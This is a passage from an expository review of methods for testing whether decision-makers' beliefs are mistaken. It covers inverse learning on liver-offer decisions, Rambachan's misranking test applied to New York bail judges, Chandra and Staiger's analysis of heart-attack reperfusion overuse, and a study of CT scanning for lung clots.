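AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen offer that a centre accepted a higher score than a randomly chosen one that it declined, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Average precision is the share of a method's highest-ranked offers that were actually accepted, averaged over different cut-offs.

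Inverse online learning ranked the pair correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 80% for deep imitation. The lead is small but larger than the reported margins of error (0.006 and 0.002). On average precision, inverse online learning led RCAL by 0.015, only slightly more than its own margin of error of 0.011. Chan and colleagues attribute the advantage to a policy that can change over time. That is plausible, since deep imitation hardly improved on linear imitation, but a new allocation rule would also give an advantage to a method that can change. Giving deep imitation the date of each offer would show how much of the lead comes from tracking changes over calendar time.

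A good score is evidence for the estimated policy, meaning the acceptance rates in different contexts, but much weaker evidence for the beliefs inferred from it. In the organ example, a model with exactly the clinician's acceptance rates, 50 and 73 per cent, has an AUC of 0.62 because the clinician's choices vary unpredictably. A model of any of the three clinicians who share those rates but hold different beliefs would score the same.

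AUC is even less informative than the choice probabilities, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling α in a fitted model would make every prediction more extreme without changing the AUC.

### When the model gives the agent the true effects

The method in the bottom row adapts counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, designed the original to find out how doctors trade off several outcomes, such as the size of a tumour against side effects. The reward for action a after a patient history h is

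R(h, a) = w · E[Y(a) | h],

where Y(a) is a list of potential outcomes and w holds the weight the doctor gives to each.

The method first estimates the potential outcomes from the records, assuming consistency, overlap and no hidden confounders. It then starts with random weights, finds the best policy under those weights, and compares the outcomes that policy would accumulate with those the doctors accumulated. It adjusts the weights to narrow the gap, then repeats the search and comparison.

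Bica and colleagues applied the method to 6,631 intensive care patients who had received antibiotics. Body temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count, which agrees with clinical guidelines. The fitted policy matched 83.4 per cent of the doctors' actions, compared with 77.5 per cent for the next best method.

Bica and colleagues say they are describing how doctors behave in effect, without assuming that doctors calculate these quantities. But because the formula uses the estimated true effects, a doctor's false beliefs appear in the results as preferences. Suppose a doctor cares equally about temperature and white cell count, but thinks every drug changes temperature twice as much as it really does. This doctor makes the same choices as one who has accurate beliefs and cares twice as much about temperature, so the method would attribute the second doctor's preferences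 to the first. Bica and colleagues' simulations could not expose this problem, because the experts in them had learned to act in the same environment that generated the outcomes.

Chan and colleagues' adaptation is simpler. It estimates the true effect of accepting on survival and picks the action with the better outcome, without learning any weights from choices. Its AUC of 0.553 means that the centres' choices hardly followed the estimated effects. This isn't enough to show that centres misperceive what transplants do, because a clinician with accurate beliefs can also score poorly. In the organ example, the mistaken clinician and the accurate clinician with two thresholds have the same acceptance rates. Ranking offers by the true effects puts the sicker patients first and gives an AUC of 0.38 for both clinicians, which is worse than guessing.

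Scarcity could have a similar effect. If almost every patient would live longer by accepting, the adapted method would predict acceptance for almost every offer. A prediction that never varies has an AUC of 0.5, whatever the centres believe. A centre that declines livers to leave them for other patients would therefore look as if it were choosing at random.

The estimates of the true effects may also be poor. In the earlier example of good and poor organs, the clinician's private information alone made the estimate 0.20 too high. Chan and colleagues attribute the low score to unrealistic causal assumptions. The comparison was also uneven, because the other four methods were trained on the centres' choices, while this method used only an estimate of what would be best. So the low score is evidence against the claim that centres maximise survival and believe in effects like the estimated ones,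 but it doesn't show which part of that claim is false.

### Choices as evidence of the true effects

Researchers can also use choices in the opposite direction. If doctors know their business, a treatment they often prescribe for some kind of patient probably works for that kind of patient. Hüyük, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Expertise*, develop this idea for estimating true effects. They define two kinds of expertise, using entropy, H, which measures how unpredictable something is:

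predictive expertise = 1 − H[A | Y(1) − Y(0)] / H[A]

prognostic expertise = 1 − H[A | Y(0), Y(1)] / H[A].

Predictive expertise is 1 if the effect of treatment fully determines the action, and 0 if the effect provides no information about it. Prognostic expertise is broader and covers actions that depend on how patients would fare in general. A teacher who gives extra help to the weakest pupils has prognostic expertise, even if those pupils don't gain the most from it. The same may be true of centres that accepted livers mainly for patients with high MELD scores. The weight on MELD would then reflect how badly patients needed a liver more than how much the centre expected the offered liver to help.

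Expertise is different from success, as an example by Hüyük and colleagues illustrates. Three features A, B and C each equal −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the effect of treatment is A + B. A misinformed doctor treats when A + C is above 0, while a cautious doctor treats only when A + B is above 1. Hüyük and colleagues state that the misinformed doctor gets better results on average, but with these numbers both doctors achieve an average benefit of 2/9, half of what the best policy would achieve. Their predictive expertise differs greatly, at about 0.16 for the misinformed doctor and 1 for the cautious one.

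The definition does not require the doctor to be right about the direction of the effect. A doctor who treated exactly the patients whom treatment harms would also score 1, because the effect would fully determine the action. An observer who took that doctor's frequent prescriptions as a sign of benefit would conclude the opposite of the truth.

Hüyük and colleagues use choices more cautiously, to find out which features matter. They simulated doctors and compared several neural networks for estimating effects. The table gives the typical error in the estimated effect, as a root mean square:

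| Method | Choices follow effects | Choices follow other features | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores how doctors chose | 0.784 | 1.483 | 1.134 |
| Removes information that predicts choices | 0.936 | 1.439 | 1.188 |
| Keeps information that predicts choices | 0.751 | 1.495 | 1.123 |
| Picks one of the last two by estimated expertise | 0.751 | 1.439 | 1.096 |

Keeping the information helped when doctors responded to the effects, because the same features influenced both their choices and the effects. It hurt slightly when doctors responded to other features. Most of the gaps are small compared with the spread reported for each average, which is at least 0.126. The simulated records also contained every confounder.

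This use of choices could still work if the agent is wrong about the direction of an effect. A clinician who wrongly thinks less sick patients benefit more still bases decisions on sickness, which is the feature that matters. Inferring from the acceptance rates that less sick patients do benefit more requires much stronger assumptions. The agent must care about the outcome in question, have a similar threshold for every group, and hold beliefs that at least rank the groups correctly.

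An observer looking for misperception can't make that last assumption, because it is the one being tested. Suppose the observer estimates the true effect for sicker patients by averaging good trial evidence of +0.15 with the clinician's apparent belief of +0.05. The estimate becomes +0.10, so the clinician's error appears to be 0.05 instead of the 0.10 that the trial evidence alone would show.

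## Testing whether perceived effects are mistaken

To show that a belief is wrong, an observer needs an estimate of the true effect that doesn't assume the agent is right. If mutual observability holds, the observer can get this estimate from the agent's own records with few further assumptions.

### True effects from the same records

Under mutual observability, the agent knows nothing about a case beyond the recorded context, x. If it still accepts some offers and declines others in the same context, something else must vary. Call that U, and picture it as a number between 0 and 1 that the agent draws for each case, acting when U is below π(x). Within a context, the action then depends on U alone. So if U is independent of the potential outcomes, the action is too:

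(Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ U | X implies (Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ A | X.

The second statement is the condition of no unmeasured confounding, so the observer can compare accepted and declined offers within each context, as before.

The independence of U is an extra assumption, because mutual observability restricts only what the agent knows. For example, a tired surgeon might decline more offers and also operate less well. Mutual observability could still hold, since tiredness isn't information about the patient. But the accepted transplants would come mostly from the surgeon's better days, so the records would overstate the average effect of a transplant.

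The comparison also requires overlap, meaning that among similar patients, some offers are accepted and others declined. If a clinician accepts every offer, an observer needs a trial, or records from a centre that sometimes declines, to find out whether that is a mistake. A sharp cut-off, like the one at sickness grade 25 in an earlier example, is a partial exception. Patients just on either side of it are nearly alike, so an observer can compare their survival to find the true effect at that grade, though not at grades 10 or 35. A clinician with a threshold of zero must believe the effect at the cut-off is zero, and the observer can check that belief against the true effect.

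Even with overlap, the true effect is harder to estimate than the perceived one. With 100 offers for sicker patients, half of them accepted, the standard error is about 0.09 for the true effect, compared with 0.01 for the perceived effect. Reducing the true effect's standard error to 0.01 would take about 8,500 offers. If the clinician accepted 99 per cent of 1,000 offers, it would be about 0.16, which is larger than the effect.

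Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, deal with limited overlap by choosing a subsample in which they can estimate the effect well. This tends to discard the contexts in which the agent nearly always makes the same choice. Those may be the contexts where the agent is most confident and most wrong, so an observer looking for false beliefs could miss them.

### What the clinician's errors cost

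Suppose the observer of the organ example knows that α = 20 and β = 0.05, and has enough records to estimate the true effects precisely. The last two columns describe a clinician with accurate beliefs and the same α and β:

| Patients | Perceived effect | True effect | Acceptance | Survival lost per offer | Acceptance if accurate | Survival lost if accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker | +0.05 | +0.15 | 50% | 0.075 | 88% | 0.018 |
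| Less sick | +0.10 | −0.02 | 73% | 0.015 | 20% | 0.004 |

The perceived effect is 0.05 lower for sicker patients than for less sick ones, but the true effect is 0.17 higher.

The baseline for these losses is accepting every offer for sicker patients and none for the others. The clinician declines half the offers for sicker patients, each of which would have added 0.15 to survival, and so loses 0.075 per offer. Some loss would remain even with accurate beliefs, since this clinician wavers and wants a gain of 0.05 before operating. The false beliefs account for about 0.057 of the loss per offer for sicker patients and 0.011 for the less sick. The second figure is smaller, even though the error about less sick patients is slightly larger (0.12 against 0.10), because those transplants do little harm.

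These calculations fail if the clinician can tell good organs from poor ones using information that isn't in the records. Rambachan developed a test that allows the agent to have any kind of private information.

### Outcomes missing for one choice

Rambachan's main example is a judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial. The outcome is whether the defendant would fail to appear in court if released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that, in practice, detained defendants always appear. The effect of release on failure to appear therefore equals the risk of failure after release, and the perceived effect is the risk the judge expects.

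We can measure that risk only for released defendants, because nobody learns whether the detained ones would have come back. Employers likewise never see the work of applicants they reject. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It is worse than having less data, because the judge may have detained people for good reasons that the records omit. Those people would then be riskier than released defendants with the same file.

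*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes one way to fill the gap, by assuming a bad outcome whenever several decision-makers consistently reject a case. That would be circular here because it takes for granted that their shared judgement is correct.

Rambachan leaves the gap open and asks whether anything could justify the judge's decisions. The recorded facts divide into x₀ and x₁ as before, and only those in x₀ may affect what the judge wants. The judge may also have private information, V. The decisions are consistent with accurate beliefs if the observer can find some preferences and some distribution of V that meet three conditions:

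- Every decision is the best one, given x, V and the judge's preferences.
- Once x and V are known, the decision is independent of the outcome.
- The model reproduces the recorded decisions and outcomes, with the missing outcomes filled in some way that the observer considers possible.

If nothing meets all three conditions, Rambachan concludes that the judge makes "systematic prediction mistakes". The second condition is again no unmeasured confounding, now with V added to the context. The observer cannot adjust for V, but can show that no possible V would explain the choices.

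### The misranking test

Suppose the judge assigns one loss to releasing someone who then fails to appear and another to detaining someone who would have appeared. Let t be the loss from a needless detention, in units where the two losses add up to 1. For a defendant with risk p, the expected loss is p(1 − t) from releasing and (1 − p)t from detaining. The judge should therefore release when p is below t and detain when it is above. The threshold t may depend on x₀ but not on x₁ or V.

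Every released defendant then has a perceived risk of at most t, and every detained one a perceived risk of at least t. If the judge's beliefs are accurate, the average perceived risk in a group equals the group's actual failure rate. So for any two groups with the same x₀,

failure rate among the released in one group ≤ t(x₀) ≤ failure rate among the detained in the other.

The inequality does not depend on the judge's private information, because it holds for averages whatever the judge saw in the courtroom. Rambachan proves that, with costs of this form, a judge's decisions are consistent with accurate beliefs exactly when no released group has a failure rate above the highest possible rate for any detained group with the same x₀.

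In an invented case, two groups of defendants are the same age and face the same kind of charge, but one group has missed court dates before and the other has a clean record. Of the defendants with missed dates whom the judge releases, 40 per cent fail to appear. Of those with clean records whom the judge detains, at most 25 per cent would have failed to appear. The threshold would have to be at least 0.40 and at most 0.25, which is impossible. The judge could reduce failures to appear without jailing more people by releasing fewer defendants from the first group and more from the second.

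The example shows why the test needs both an exclusion restriction and a limit on the missing outcomes. Without the restriction, the threshold could be 0.40 for one group and 0.25 for the other. Without the limit, all the detained defendants with clean records might have failed to appear.

The 25 per cent in the example can come from other judges' cases, if courts assign cases at random. Suppose our judge hears 200 defendants with clean records, releases 140 and detains 60, and 14 of those released fail to appear. More lenient colleagues hear 200 similar defendants and release 190, of whom 19 fail to appear. Even if all ten they detained would have failed, releasing all 200 would produce at most 29 failures. Our judge's releases account for 14, which leaves at most 15 among the 60 detained, or 25 per cent.

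This calculation assumes only that the lenient judges and the stricter judge receive the same mix of defendants, not that the lenient judges would release everyone the stricter judge releases.

Rambachan relaxes mutual observability only in part, allowing the judge to know things that the records omit but still assuming that the judge has taken in everything they contain. A judge who never looked at the list of missed court dates would therefore fail the test, even after reasoning perfectly from everything else.

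Passing the test does not show that a judge's beliefs are accurate, either. If a judge overestimated the odds of failure by the same factor for everyone, the judge's decisions would match those of an accurate judge with a lower threshold. As with the clinician's β, nobody could distinguish the two judges by their choices, even knowing the outcome for every released defendant.

### Measuring overreaction and underreaction

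When a judge fails the test, the observer can also estimate what kind of false belief would explain it. Rambachan compares the odds of failure that the judge believes in with the true odds:

δ(x) = [believed odds of failure in x] / [true odds of failure in x].

Suppose two groups x and x′ have the same x₀, and x is the riskier group. The ratio δ(x)/δ(x′) shows how strongly the judge's beliefs respond to the difference between the groups. The judge underreacts to this difference if the ratio is below 1 and overreacts if it is above 1.

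Rambachan gives an example in which the true risks are 4/5 and 1/5, but the judge believes they are 2/3 and 1/3. The true odds are 4 and 1/4, which differ by a factor of 16, while the believed odds are 2 and 1/2, which differ by a factor of 4. The ratio of the believed factor to the true one is 1/4. It would also be 1/4 if the judge believed the risks were 3/4 and 3/7, so the ratio measures how much the judge's beliefs respond to differences between groups but does not determine the level of those beliefs.

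The observer can limit this ratio without seeing any beliefs. A judge who misjudges the odds behaves like an accurate judge whose threshold differs between groups. Call this apparent threshold s(x). It must lie between the failure rate of the released and the highest possible rate of the detained in that group, and

δ(x)/δ(x′) = [(1 − s(x))/s(x)] / [(1 − s(x′))/s(x′)].

In the invented case, the apparent threshold is at least 0.40 for defendants with missed dates and at most 0.25 for those with clean records. The numerator is therefore at most 1.5 and the denominator at least 3, which makes the ratio at most 0.5. This means the believed odds ratio between the groups is at most half the true odds ratio. "Underreaction" also covers beliefs that run in the wrong direction. If the riskier group's true odds were sixteen times the other group's, a ratio below 1/16 would mean that the judge thought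 the riskier group was safer.

### The 25 busiest judges in New York

Rambachan applied the test to arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. New York suited the test because judges there were required to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear, and because the courts assigned judges to shifts by rotation, which made the matching of judges to cases close to random within a given courtroom and shift. Of 1,460,462 cases, 758,027 involved a decision about release. Further restrictions, including limiting the sample to Black and white defendants, left 569,256 cases and 265 judges.

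Rambachan tested the 25 judges with the most cases, who each heard at least 5,000 and together heard 243,118. They released 73.6 per cent of defendants. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports that 14.6 per cent of those released failed to appear.

The files were too detailed to compare directly. Even if Rambachan had reduced every characteristic to two values, there would have been 134,062 kinds of defendant, with about four cases of each. So Rambachan trained a statistical model to predict failure among defendants released by other judges, and used it to sort each of the 25 judges' cases into ten levels of predicted risk. Judges with accurate beliefs should not misrank these broader groups either, so the test remains valid, though it can miss mistakes within a level. The model was only moderately accurate (AUC 0.69).

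To limit the missing outcomes, Rambachan used the most lenient fifth of judges, among others. The test then compared released defendants from the riskier half with detained defendants from the safer half, under four assumptions about what might affect a judge's preferences:

| What may affect preferences | Judges who fail | Judges who fail after correction |
|---|---|---|
| No characteristic of the defendant | 48% | 24% |
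| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction is needed because one or two of 25 accurate judges could fail by chance when each is tested at the 5 per cent level. The main result, that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes, comes from the third row and refers to five of the 25 busiest judges. Rambachan's abstract for the 2024 journal version gives the same figure, but says the mistakes are about "misconduct risk" instead of failure to appear.

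It seems sensible to let preferences depend on race, because Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, found evidence of racial bias among judges in the same city, using a more restrictive model. The last row is more surprising, because more judges failed when preferences could depend on the charge as well as race, which should make the test easier to pass. This may be because Rambachan rebuilt the risk levels for each version.

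The conclusion held under several changes to the method. With a wider outcome that included rearrest, at least 64 per cent of judges failed the test. When the test allowed judges to weigh missed court dates, violent crime and other crime separately, at least 20 per cent failed. Rambachan also found similar results after replacing the limits from lenient judges with the assumption that detained defendants, if released, would have committed misconduct at no more than some multiple of the rate among released defendants.

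*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge who sets bail doesn't determine whether the defendant is released or detained, because the defendant may or may not pay. When Rambachan redefined the choice as one between releasing defendants without conditions and setting bail, at least 32 per cent of judges made decisions that accurate beliefs about whether defendants would pay and appear in court could not explain.

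Wherever the data were informative, the judges who failed had a ratio below 1 between the riskiest and safest tenths of defendants, which means they acted as if the two groups differed less than they actually did. Each judge's largest misranking involved the riskiest or safest fifth, and usually Black defendants. Rambachan found no misrankings among the middle six levels, but this is weak evidence that the judges were accurate there, because risks in the middle are close together and errors are harder to distinguish from the uncertainty about detained defendants.

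Rambachan and Ludwig also estimated the minimum share of each judge's decisions that accurate beliefs couldn't explain. For the 12 judges who failed before the correction, with preferences that could depend on race and age, this share ranged from 6 to 42 per cent, with a median of 31. They valued the median judge's mistakes as highly as a fall of 9.9 percentage points in failures to appear, or 12.1 points if preferences could depend on race and charge. Both figures are hard to take literally, because only about 11 per cent of all defendants across the 25 judges were both released and absent from court.

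### Underreaction without a false belief

A judge may fail the test because the exclusion restriction is false. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine* that judges may weigh deterrence and retribution as well as risk. If judges wanted to punish people with long criminal records, the records would belong in x₀, but the New York test lets records affect only beliefs. That motive can't explain the results, though, because judges who were harsher towards people with long records would detain more of the riskiest defendants and would seem to overreact.

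Apparent underreaction to risk requires the opposite motive, one that favors releasing riskier defendants. Rambachan and Ludwig consider a defendant's family circumstances, which the judge may learn about in the courtroom. If defendants with small children missed court more often and judges were more reluctant to jail them, judges with accurate beliefs would release some high-risk defendants and could fail the test. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore describe their results as a joint test of whether the judge's beliefs are accurate and the exclusion restriction holds.

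A judge with accurate beliefs could also fail the test by choosing inconsistently. Suppose a judge correctly believes that one group has a 10 per cent risk of failure and another 40 per cent, and releases 90 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second, choosing at random within each. The released defendants in the risky group fail at a rate of 40 per cent, and the detained ones in the safe group would have failed at 10 per cent. If the limits on the missing outcomes were tight enough, this judge would fail the test, because in Rambachan's model an agent chooses at random only when it is indifferent. Under the logistic rule, the same choices could come from accurate beliefs and a modest α.

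The inconsistent judge would also seem to underreact greatly. With exact limits on the missing outcomes, the apparent thresholds would be 0.10 and 0.40, and the ratio would be 1/6. Since the true odds differ sixfold, an observer would infer that the judge saw no difference between the groups, even though the judge releases three times as many people from the safer group.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give reasons to expect such noise. Judges can learn something useful from signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, but fatigue and a defendant's demeanour, which predict little, may also sway them. A threshold that changes over the years would have a similar effect. If a judge was lenient in 2009 and strict in 2012, pooling the two years would compare risky defendants released in 2009 with safe ones detained in 2012.

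Rambachan suggests that inattention may explain the underreaction, but does not test for it. Research on bail in the United Kingdom, cited in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), fits this suggestion. It found that judges relied on a few cues and considered them in a fixed order. Such judges would respond too little to the rest of the file. Telling them the risks might help, but a judge who already knew the risks and decided inconsistently would need something else, such as a fixed rule.

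### Replacing a judge with an algorithm

Rambachan also simulated what would happen if an algorithm took over some or all of the decisions. The algorithm released defendants whose predicted risk was below a threshold. Rambachan scored the results by counting failures to appear and needless detentions, and varied the weight of a needless detention relative to a failure to appear. Because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, Rambachan compared the policies using the worst result for each that was compatible with the data.

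Using the algorithm for all defendants in place of the judges who had failed the test improved the worst case under most weightings, but it didn't help, or did harm, when a needless detention counted between 0.3 and 0.8 times as much as a failure to appear. Replacing these judges only for the riskiest and safest fifths of defendants never made the worst case worse, and sometimes improved it by 20 per cent. Fully replacing judges who had passed the test could also make things worse, probably because judges know things the algorithm doesn't, and this knowledge is useful where they aren't making large mistakes.

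A better worst case doesn't guarantee a better actual result, because the true outcomes could lie anywhere within the limits. The data also predate New York's 2019 bail reform, which changed when judges may set bail. Judges can also override an algorithm's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found in their review that judges often do so, and that such advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions.

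## Mistaken beliefs in hospital treatment decisions

Checking a doctor's beliefs usually means estimating two unknown outcomes, one with treatment and one without, rather than the single outcome needed to check a judge's beliefs about bail. Chandra and Staiger (2020), in *Identifying Sources of Inefficiency in Healthcare*, did this for heart attacks when they studied why American hospitals treated similar patients at very different rates. They concluded that most hospitals overused one treatment, partly because the hospitals were wrong about how good they were at it.

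The treatment was reperfusion, which restores blood flow to the heart after a clot has blocked an artery. Doctors can dissolve the clot with a drug, which can cause dangerous bleeding, or open the artery with a balloon. In these data, from the mid-1990s, over 90 per cent of patients who had reperfusion received the drugs. Hospital staff make the decision quickly, usually without the family, and their main aim is to keep the patient alive. Survival is therefore a better measure of what the agent wants here than it would be for a chronic illness.

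### Skill or overuse

A hospital may treat many patients because it is good at the treatment, or because it treats people who do not benefit. Chandra and Staiger separate these explanations with a version of the Roy model. The expected benefit for a patient at hospital h is

b = k_h + w·x + v.

Here k_h is the hospital's comparative advantage, which is how much more its patients gain from reperfusion, compared with its usual care, than similar patients gain elsewhere. w·x is a weighted sum of the recorded facts, and v is whatever the doctors noticed that isn't in the records. The hospital treats when b exceeds its threshold, β_h. A hospital that judges benefits correctly and cares only about survival has a threshold of zero. If the threshold is below zero, the hospital treats some patients whom the treatment harms.

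Treatment rates depend only on the difference k_h − β_h, so they cannot distinguish a skilled hospital from an overeager one. Outcomes can. Among treated patients, the average benefit is

E[b | treated] = β_h + g(I), where I = k_h + w·x − β_h.

The quantity I measures how far the typical patient of a given kind lies above the threshold. This distance determines how often the hospital treats such patients. g(I) is the average amount by which the treated patients exceed the threshold. Two groups with the same chance of treatment have the same I, so any difference in their average benefit must come from a difference in their thresholds.

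At each of two invented hospitals, v is equally likely to take any value between −0.10 and +0.10, and frail patients benefit 0.13 less than ordinary ones.

| | Skilled hospital | Overeager hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0 | −0.05 |
| Average benefit, all ordinary patients | +0.05 | 0 |
| Ordinary patients treated | 75% | 75% |
| Average benefit among those treated | +0.075 | +0.025 |
| Frail patients treated | 10% | 10% |
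| Average benefit among those treated | +0.01 | −0.04 |

The hospitals treat at identical rates, but the benefit differs by 0.05 in both groups, which is the difference in thresholds. The frail patients also show roughly where each threshold lies, because when a hospital rarely treats some kind of patient, the few it treats are just above its threshold. Economists call them marginal patients, because the hospital is almost indifferent about treating them. If treatment harms marginal patients, the hospital is overusing it.

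This test allows doctors to have private information, v, but assumes that v varies equally at every hospital. A hospital with better diagnostics could pick out the patients who gain most, and would then appear to have a higher threshold. If v varied more at some hospitals, benefit should rise less steeply with the chance of treatment there. Chandra and Staiger found no significant difference in this slope by treatment rate, number of patients or teaching status, though the estimate for major teaching hospitals was close to significance.

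### What the heart attack records showed

The data came from the charts of 138,957 patients at 4,690 hospitals. The patients were on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. Nineteen per cent had reperfusion within 12 hours, and 81 per cent of all patients were alive after 30 days. Chandra and Staiger estimated the benefit by comparing treated and untreated patients with similar charts.

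Reperfusion raised the average treated patient's chance of surviving 30 days by about 4 percentage points. Hospitals tended to choose the right patients, since an increase of one standard deviation in the index I roughly doubled the benefit. But among patients with the same chance of treatment, the benefit was about one percentage point smaller at hospitals that were one standard deviation more aggressive in treating.

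Chandra and Staiger then looked at patients with less than a 20 per cent chance of receiving reperfusion. Treatment reduced these patients' survival at hospitals with average or high treatment rates, and had an effect near zero only at hospitals with the lowest rates. This is the evidence that most hospitals overused reperfusion.

Hospitals also differed in skill. In log odds of survival, the standard deviation across hospitals was about 0.32 for comparative advantage and 0.33 for thresholds, while the average benefit to treated patients was about 0.27. Requiring every hospital to treat at the same rate would therefore ignore real differences in how much the treatment helps from one hospital to another.

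Unrecorded facts could still distort these estimates. If doctors gave the drug to some unlikely candidates as a last resort because the patients were visibly dying, the drug would appear to harm marginal patients even if it did nothing. To rule this out, Chandra and Staiger assume that the unrecorded facts affecting a patient's benefit are unrelated to how the patient would fare without treatment.

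They support the assumption by comparing their estimates with nine randomised trials, in which reperfusion cut deaths within 35 days from 11.5 to 9.6 per cent, an effect of 0.20 in log odds. Their estimate from the hospital records was 0.42 without adjustment and 0.21 after adjusting for everything in the charts.

The match supports the estimated average effect, but the claim that hospitals overused reperfusion rests on patients they rarely treated. Trials exclude many people for whom a treatment looks risky. The hospital patients were also sicker than those in the trials, with 19 per cent dying within 30 days. The trials therefore don't confirm that reperfusion harmed the marginal patients.

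### A wrong belief or a low threshold

The overeager hospital in the table may really have a low threshold, or it may wrongly think it is as good as the skilled hospital, just as a judge who overestimates risk looks like one with a lower threshold. If a hospital believes its advantage is k̃_h and has a true threshold of zero, its apparent threshold is

β_h = k_h − k̃_h.

An apparent threshold of −0.05 then means the hospital overestimates its advantage by 0.05. The marginal-patient test can detect overuse but cannot show which explanation is right.

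Chandra and Staiger looked for signs of other motives, such as for-profit hospitals overtreating to make money or teaching hospitals overtreating to gain practice. If hospitals had these motives, their treated patients should gain less from treatment than treated patients elsewhere who had the same chance of being treated. They found no sign of this for ownership, teaching status, size or several other characteristics (p = 0.96 for all of them together).

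This result makes those motives less likely, but it does not count against motives that hospitals of every type may share, such as fear of being sued for doing nothing. It also leaves some room for financial motives, because the estimates are consistent with a threshold about 0.11 lower at for-profit hospitals than at non-profit ones, a difference equal to a third of the standard deviation across hospitals.

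The other evidence comes from a model of how hospitals learn. Each hospital receives a noisy signal of its advantage, S = k_h + noise, and forms the belief k̃_h = c·S. The best value of c is the signal's reliability r, the share of the variation in S that reflects real differences between hospitals. Chandra and Staiger estimate r at 0.065 and c at 0.154. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that hospitals know very little about how good they are and give their signals more than twice the weight they should.

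This step is much less convincing than the evidence of overuse. Chandra and Staiger assume that every apparent threshold is a misperception. Their basic model fits six estimates with six adjustable quantities, so it would fit perfectly even if hospitals had other motives. The standard errors, 0.106 for r and 0.169 for c, are also larger than the estimates. Chandra and Staiger can still reject the hypothesis that c equals r, because aggressive hospitals tend to have low apparent thresholds. But a hospital that deliberately chose a low threshold would also treat more aggressively.

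The comparison between large and small hospitals provides stronger evidence. A hospital that sees few heart attacks has little chance to learn how well it treats them, and the estimated reliability was 0.019 for hospitals with 20 or fewer patients in the data and 0.069 for those with more than 80. Each estimate is imprecise, but a model that assumed equal reliability across hospital sizes fitted much worse (p < 0.0001). However, deliberate thresholds might also vary more among small hospitals if one doctor's habits have more influence there.

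A better test would be to tell hospitals how much their own patients benefit. Chandra and Staiger predict that hospitals that respond would stop treating some of the least suitable patients, and that survival would improve, mainly at small hospitals. A hospital that already knew it was harming marginal patients would have no reason to change. In the hiring experiment described earlier, researchers likewise told employers the workers' true scores.

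### Where the 44 per cent comes from

Chandra and Staiger estimate that removing all misallocation would increase the total benefit of reperfusion by 44 per cent. For each hospital, the average loss per patient is roughly

½ · β_h² · (fall in the probability of treatment per unit rise in the threshold).

The loss grows with the square of the threshold because a hospital further from zero makes the wrong decision for more patients and harms each of them more. The thresholds have a standard deviation of 0.327, and the share of patients treated falls by 0.26 for each unit the threshold rises. Variation between hospitals therefore lowers the benefit by 0.014 in log odds per patient. The current benefit, averaged over treated and untreated patients, is about 0.05, so removing this variation would raise it by 28 per cent.

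The remaining 16 per cent comes from a general tendency to overtreat. Chandra and Staiger call this part "more speculative". They take the average threshold to be −0.25, the estimated effect on patients with about a 5 per cent chance of treatment. For these patients, unrecorded facts are the greatest concern and the trials are least informative. The 44 per cent also covers misallocation from every cause, so better information could achieve all of it only if every non-zero threshold came from a mistaken belief.

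A less ambitious policy would be to stop treating patients for whom the model predicts harm from reperfusion, who made up about 18 per cent of those treated. This would increase the total benefit by 14 per cent. If all hospitals acted as if they were equally skilled, they would lose 0.013 per patient compared with perfect knowledge of their skills. They lose almost the same amount now, 0.014, because their beliefs are such a poor guide to how their skills actually differ.

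### Scans for lung clots

The heart attack study concerns hospitals' beliefs about themselves, while *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) studies beliefs about patients. Doctors in emergency departments use CT scans to look for pulmonary embolisms, which are blockages in an artery of the lung, usually clots. A scan's benefit depends on how likely it is to find an embolism. The estimation is easier here because a patient who isn't scanned cannot have a positive result, so only the outcome with a scan is unknown.

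The data covered 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients from 2000 to 2009. Doctors scanned 3.8 per cent of them, and 6.9 per cent of the scans were positive. In the model, a doctor orders a scan when the believed risk of a clot exceeds that doctor's threshold, β_d. The doctor gives the recorded risk factors the weights w̃, while the weights that predict a positive scan are w. Among scanned patients,

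P(positive) = β_d + (w − w̃)·x + g(I).

The first and last terms are the same as in the hospital model. If doctors weighted everything correctly, the middle term would vanish, and risk factors would not help predict the scan result once we knew the doctor's threshold and the patient's chance of being scanned. Doctors underweight any factor that still predicts positive scans.

The last column of this table gives the error in the risk doctors seem to assign to each factor, after adjustment for the others:

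| Patient characteristic | Scanned, with / without it | Positive, with / without it | Error in implied risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay in past 30 days | 4.7% / 3.8% | 19.8% / 6.6% | −10.7 points |
| Earlier pulmonary embolism | 7.3% / 3.8% | 18.8% / 6.9% | −6.7 points |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7% / 3.8% | 10.2% / 6.8% | −3.0 points |
| Black | 3.1% / 3.9% | 8.5% / 6.8% | −2.6 points |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 4.7% / 3.6% | 5.2% / 7.4% | +1.8 points |
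| Ischaemic heart disease | 3.8% / 3.8% | 5.7% / 7.9% | +2.3 points |

Doctors seem to give too little weight to medical history and too much to diseases that cause similar symptoms, such as breathlessness and chest pain. *Diagnosing Physician Error*, a talk on testing for heart attacks, similarly reports that doctors give too much weight to symptoms and too little to laboratory results and vital signs.

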